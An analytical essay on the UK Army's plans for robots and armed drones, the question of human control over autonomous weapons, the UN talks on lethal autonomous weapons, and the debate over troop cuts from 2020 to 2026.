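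The weak part of Carns's answer is "when required", because it covers two different cases. In the first, a commander decides in advance that a drone may attack tanks in a certain valley after it loses its radio link, so a person has set the conditions and can answer for them. In the second, the software determines that the situation requires it to stop requesting human approval, and no person has made that choice. His answer also fits poorly with the stricter promise that the campaigners had quoted in 2020, which made no exception for an enemy with fewer scruples.

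Jamming gives armies a practical reason to want machines that can kill without a human decision, because a drone that needs an operator's approval to strike is useless once it loses contact. According to Semafor, drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

Jamming may also have caused an accident that illustrates the danger. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at an oil facility in Russia hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which jamming confused the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the operators chose a lawful kind of target and the drones found a matching one in the wrong country. The UnHerd essayist could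 find nobody to blame for this kind of mistake.

### The Defence Investment Plan

In *The Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, a month after Carns's interview, the UK Ministry of Defence promised more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years. Drone Wars had reported that Carns expected around £4 billion for uncrewed systems.

Both generals had left open whether the robots would be armed, but the ministry promised an Army transformed by "armed autonomous vehicles and drones". It allotted £220 million to Project NYX, which is to provide up to 24 armed drones by 2030 to fly alongside Apache helicopters. It allotted another £150 million to start developing and producing uncrewed ground vehicles, some of which will directly support troops in close combat.

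MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a company blog post, claimed that the plan included a line about future weapons making targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. The plan has no such line, but there is also no rule that a human must authorise each strike.

Under its 2026 plan, the ministry wants to spend £1.8 billion on a Digital Targeting Web, a network that will "connect sensors, deciders, and effectors". In 2020 Carleton-Smith had left out the decision between finding a target and firing at it. The plan includes "deciders" to make that decision, but the ministry did not specify that they must be people.

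Elsewhere in the plan, the ministry described Project ASGARD, the Army's system for finding and striking targets, as "connecting sensors, AI, and weapons to find, decide, and strike" faster than any adversary. Taken literally, this means that the sensors find, the AI decides and the weapons strike. The wording may just be loose, because the ministry also promised £80 million for software to "help commanders make faster and better decisions", which leaves the decisions to commanders.

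An academic had objected to the targeting web when the government first proposed it in 2025. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* points out that the laws of war oblige those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to make sure that the target is military, and argues that this takes human judgement. A faster network could preserve that judgement, but if its main selling point is speed, officers will be under pressure to spend less time on it.

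The ministry put off the questions Carns had raised. It promised "clear policy frameworks" on the responsible use of AI later, and gave its new Uncrewed Systems Centre a leading role in regulation. The 2022 wording stands until the ministry publishes something different.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks that prompted the campaign's letter were still going on six years later. In September 2025, according to The Cove, 42 states jointly called for meaningful human control. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

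About 100 states had wanted legally binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The forum for these talks decides by consensus, so any one state can block negotiations.

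The decision was to write rules, but it left open whether they would be binding. Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". A diplomat from a country that favoured new laws told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), was gloomier and described the effort to set rules as stalled.

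In 2020 Britain opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law was enough. By 2024 it was telling the UN that no state should have fully autonomous weapons, but it was using its own definition of the term. British forces will have to change very little if the drafters adopt that definition, but if they adopt the campaigners' limits, the ministry will have to specify what each armed drone may attack, where, and for how long.

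## The charge that robots would excuse a smaller army

Carter had described his army of 120,000 in more detail in March 2020, eight months before he appeared on Sky. He divided it into 30,000 robots, 30,000 to 40,000 reservists, 40,000 regulars and 20,000 civilians. Regulars are full-time soldiers, while most reservists train part-time and the Army calls them up when needed. The figures add up to 120,000 only with the lower number of reservists, so he was speaking in round numbers.

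In January 2020 the Army had 108,480 people in uniform, of whom 78,620 were full-time soldiers and 29,860 were reservists. Carter's army would have had between 70,000 and 80,000. All the cuts would have come from the regulars, whose number would have dropped by about half, while the reserve would have stayed the same size or grown by up to a third.

Anyone who remembered those figures had good reason to think robots would replace soldiers. But in November, Carter gave only the total and the number of robots. He did not describe the other 90,000 people, and whether he wanted a bigger or smaller army depends on who they were.

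| Who the 90,000 might be | Change from January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Full-time soldiers only, with reservists on top | 11,380 more full-time soldiers |
| Regulars and reservists | 18,480 fewer people in uniform |
| Regulars, reservists and 20,000 civilians | 38,480 fewer people in uniform |

Nothing Carter said on Sky rules out the larger army in the top row, but the bottom row is the most likely because it fits his March breakdown. There is no report of Carleton-Smith giving a similar breakdown, and the "combat mass" he promised in September would have come from giving robots to existing crews.

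### Planned soldiers and real ones

News reports gave different sizes for the Army, partly because it had fewer soldiers than ministers had planned. In early 2021 the plan was for 82,000 soldiers, but the Army had only about 76,500. Ripley (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, blamed recruitment problems for the gap, which had lasted several years. A reduction to 72,500 therefore cut the planned strength by nearly 10,000 but the actual number of soldiers by only about 4,000.

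Officials also count soldiers in several ways. Some totals include recruits in training, and some include the Gurkhas, whom the Army recruits in Nepal. Adding the reservists raises any total by more than 25,000. This is how Boris Johnson could tell MPs that the Army would still number over 100,000, a statement recorded in PoliticsHome's *Defence Secretary Ben Wallace Refuses To Deny Reports*.

In November 2021 the government raised its target for the Army's size by 500, to 73,000, according to Ripley. In *Army Restructuring*, Labour's spokesman, Coaker (2021), asked ministers to pause the reductions and reverse them if necessary. The new target made the planned cut slightly smaller, but in the same debate Baroness Smith of Newnham, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether it meant a cut or an increase, since the Army still had about 76,000 soldiers.

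### Wallace's case for fewer soldiers

Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, presented the Defence Command Paper to MPs on 22 March 2021 and announced that the Army would be cut to 72,500 by 2025. His reason, as recorded in the House of Commons' *Integrated Review* (2021), was that better technology and quicker deployment would mean "greater effect can be delivered by fewer people". He promised there would be no redundancies, so the Army would have to shrink by recruiting fewer people than the number who left.

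Carter made much the same argument in public. According to ITV News, he said three days before the announcement that the forces' lethality and relevance mattered more than their size.

But the new Army equipment Wallace listed was mostly crewed tanks, armoured vehicles and attack helicopters, along with air defence, electronic warfare and uncrewed surveillance aircraft. He did not offer 30,000 robots in exchange for the soldiers, and he warned against "slicing away the battle-proven on the promise of novelty".

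John Healey, Labour's shadow defence secretary, thought Wallace was doing that. He welcomed the new technology but said it might take years to arrive, so the plan meant "cuts now with a promise of jam tomorrow". This was a strong objection, because the soldiers were to go by 2025, while the government did not expect its new tanks and troop carriers to be fully ready until 2030. Even if technology could eventually do the work of 10,000 soldiers, the Army would spend several years without either the soldiers or the technology.

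Healey also reminded Wallace of Johnson's promise in the 2019 election campaign: "We will not be cutting our armed forces in any form." Wallace had answered this on Sky the day before his statement, saying, "The threat changes, we change with it."

Drax, a Conservative MP, told the Commons the next day that he was "appalled and shocked" by the cut to the Army's "critical mass". He also asked for a guarantee that the government would build the ships, planes and vehicles it had promised. He did not mention robots or either general.

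### The debate of 14 April 2021

Labour forced a full debate three weeks later. Healey told MPs that technology could destroy an enemy but not seize and hold ground. Forces News' *Shadow Defence Secretary On Troop Cuts* quotes him as saying, "Drones and robots don't win hearts and minds". He added that they did not mend broken societies or give Covid jabs, as soldiers were doing at the time.

His fuller argument is in the official record, the House of Commons' *Strength of the UK's Armed Forces* (2021). He argued that a smaller army would have fewer people for emergencies and fewer well-trained troops ready to leave at short notice. It would also find long campaigns harder to sustain, because fresh units must replace those that come home to rest, as they did in Northern Ireland, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. He also feared for Britain's reputation, and quoted General Sir David Richards, a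 former head of the armed forces, who had said that further cuts would mean allies no longer took Britain seriously as a military power.

The point about long campaigns is the hardest for supporters of robots to answer, because the people who operate and repair a robot need leave even though the robot does not. If a machine needs a crew of two on every tour, an army that wants to keep it abroad for years must train several crews.

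Stewart McDonald, the Scottish National Party's defence spokesman, asked the government to cancel the cut even if that cost more. He objected that ministers treated opponents of the cut as old-fashioned and set one kind of capability against another. He also asked what "democratic and human oversight" there would be as the forces relied more on drones, a concern he shared with campaigners against autonomous weapons.

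James Heappey, the armed forces minister, replied that Britain should not play "military bingo, obsessed with the metrics of previous conflicts". He said that technology had replaced horses and sails, and that forces that failed to change would lose. He argued that sending 10,000 troops to the Sahel or Libya would not solve the problems there, and that small teams training local forces could do more. But he accepted that the Army still needed "war-fighting mass" and hoped to get more of it from the reserves.

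The minister who closed the debate said more bluntly, according to Parallel Parliament, that it was a "truism" that the forces could achieve more with fewer people in uniform. That is not true of every task. A single drone operator can watch more ground than a foot patrol, but guarding a bridge or running a vaccination centre still takes about as many people as it did 20 years earlier.

Healey and McDonald both talked about machines, but neither cited what Carleton-Smith or Carter had said about robots in 2020. Healey quoted a 2015 remark in which Carter called the ability to field a fighting division the standard for judging "a credible army". The two speeches are evidence of opposition to replacing soldiers with technology, but they do not show that MPs blamed either general for the cut.

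### Did robots provide the excuse?

The clearest argument that robots would allow a smaller army came from a supporter of the idea. In *The Army's size matters less than its lethal fighting impact*, a Telegraph column from a month before the Command Paper, Coughlin (2021) wrote that data would direct "unmanned equipment and robots" in future wars. He concluded that the forces had less need to maintain their existing numbers. Unlike the MPs, he relied on Carter, though he quoted a separate interview, not the remark about 30,000 robots.

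Coughlin's main example was Azerbaijan's victory in Nagorno-Karabakh, where he said drones had done work that infantry would once have done. In *Global Britain, Global Army?*, an essay for King's College London, Anglim (2021) drew a different lesson from the same war. He thought Azerbaijan won by combining old and new weapons and by accepting casualties that would have brought down a Western government. Drones helped the Azerbaijanis, but a war that killed at least 5,000 soldiers in six weeks is poor evidence that an army can manage with fewer soldiers.

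The order of events supports the charge. Carter suggested an army with far fewer regulars in March 2020, promoted robots on television that November and defended the cut in March 2021. Wallace's reasoning was similar.

However, the Army had been shrinking for three decades before anyone proposed robots as a substitute. Anglim notes that it fell from just under 153,000 in 1989 to a planned 82,000. Carter had designed an earlier reorganisation, Army 2020, after a 2010 defence review cut the regular Army by 12,000. Anglim also describes a wider preference among Western governments for air power, special forces and local allies, which let them intervene without sending many troops.

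More than half of the 9,500 posts that Wallace cut from the plan were already unfilled because of recruitment shortfalls. A minister who wanted to save money could have accepted the Army's actual size without citing robots. Wallace set the target 4,000 lower and cited technology to justify it.

Ministers could have had a financial motive for cutting soldiers even though the defence budget was rising. The government planned to spend £188 billion on defence over four years, an increase of £24 billion, but Healey pointed out that the increase was for capital spending, such as new equipment, while the day-to-day budget that pays soldiers would fall in real terms. He estimated that 10,000 soldiers cost around half a billion pounds a year. Keeping them for four years would have taken about £2 billion of the extra £24 billion, so ministers could have afforded them by buying less equipment.

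Two ministers came close to saying that money was the reason. Jeremy Quin told Drax that there had been tough choices but "we have got the books to balance". The minister who closed the April debate said that everyone in his department would like more people in the forces, but that they had to work within limits.

Shortly before he stepped down in 2022, Carleton-Smith told Soldier magazine outright that 73,000 was "too small" and "a bit of an arbitrary figure because it's just a price point". Forces News' *Outgoing Army chief 'not comfortable' with cuts to troop numbers* reports that the number was not in the Army's proposals to the review and that it surprised him. He had been working to build the Army back up to 82,000. The previous month he had called for about 110,000 regulars and reservists.

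Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and UK Defence Journal quotes Carleton-Smith as saying that the war had highlighted the importance of "mass and size". He had been more supportive in public while the changes were under way. *British Army Future*, a post on the military blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, quotes him as calling the reorganisation the "right solution for the Army". A serving general is expected to defend the government's plan, and he could approve of the new structure while disliking the number of soldiers. His later account also fits his statement in September 2020 that the Army would need people, and it weakens the charge that he promoted robots to help ministers cut soldiers.

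Carter's position is harder to judge. UK Defence Journal reports that he later told a House of Lords committee the Army should be "in the order of 80,000", about twice the number of regulars he had imagined in March 2020. The war in Ukraine may have changed his mind, or he may never have meant the earlier figures as a recommendation.

The evidence therefore supports only part of the charge. Ministers used technology to justify a smaller army, and money was probably a large part of their reason for wanting one. None of these statements shows that either general talked about robots to prepare the public for the cut.

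### More drones and a promise of more soldiers

Labour won the 2024 election and Healey became Defence Secretary. In June 2025 he presented the Strategic Defence Review, which a former defence secretary, a retired general and a foreign policy expert had written for the government. In his *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, Healey promised to make the Army "10 times more lethal" by combining drones, autonomy and AI with tanks and artillery. He also promised to double investment in autonomous systems.

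This fits his 2021 call for "personnel and technology together", though it may sound at odds with his earlier remark that robots do not win hearts and minds. In 2025 he wanted more personnel and more technology. He set an aim of at least 76,000 full-time soldiers in the next parliament and said this was the first government in a generation to want the number of regular soldiers to rise.

The reviewers partly agreed with Carter. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), they called simple counts of people and equipment "outdated and inadequate". But they saw no scope for reducing the number of trained regulars. They wanted 20% more active reservists and, as a priority when money allowed, a small increase in the Army. Matthew Savill of RUSI asked what increasing the Army's lethality tenfold meant. Without a definition, nobody can tell how many soldiers the extra lethality could replace.

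The aim of 76,000 has the same problem as the figures of 2021, because the size of the shortfall depends on who counts as a full-time soldier. The Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026) give these totals for 1 July 2026:

| Measure | Soldiers | Below 76,000 by |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars, including recruits in training but not Gurkhas | 73,660 | 2,340 |
| Full-time trained soldiers, including Gurkhas and some reservists | 75,200 | 800 |
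| Those of them who have also trained for a specific job | 70,950 | 5,050 |

Full Fact's *What size are the UK's armed forces?* explains that personnel targets use the lowest of these figures, the number of "trade-trained" soldiers. That number rose by 310 in a year, the first annual increase since late 2021. At that rate, the Army would take about 16 years to reach 76,000.

The ministry nevertheless maintains that the Army is not undermanned. Forces News' *One-in, one-out as Ministry of Defence confirms British Army is not undermanned* compares the 73,658 regulars with the minimum of 73,000 set by the 2025 review. That total includes recruits who are not yet trained to do their jobs. By the usual measure, which counts only trade-trained soldiers, the Army is about 2,000 short of 73,000 and therefore smaller than the force Carleton-Smith considered too small.

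Robots did not cause this further decline. More regulars left the armed forces than joined from early 2022 until late 2025, and *More join British Armed Forces than leave for full year* (Allison, 2026) reports that the forces had missed their recruitment and retention targets for 14 years in a row. Almost 250,000 people applied to become regular soldiers in the two years to April 2026, but Forces News found that only about one application in 20 led to basic training, and some recruits had waited six to nine months.

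The reserves have not provided the mass Heappey hoped for either. The Army had 25,780 volunteer reservists in July 2026, about 4,000 fewer than in January 2020.

On 13 November 2026, the PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain cannot fight a serious war with a small, high-tech military* again called for "mass". It traced the dismantling of Britain's military capability back three decades, long before Carter imagined an army with 30,000 robots.
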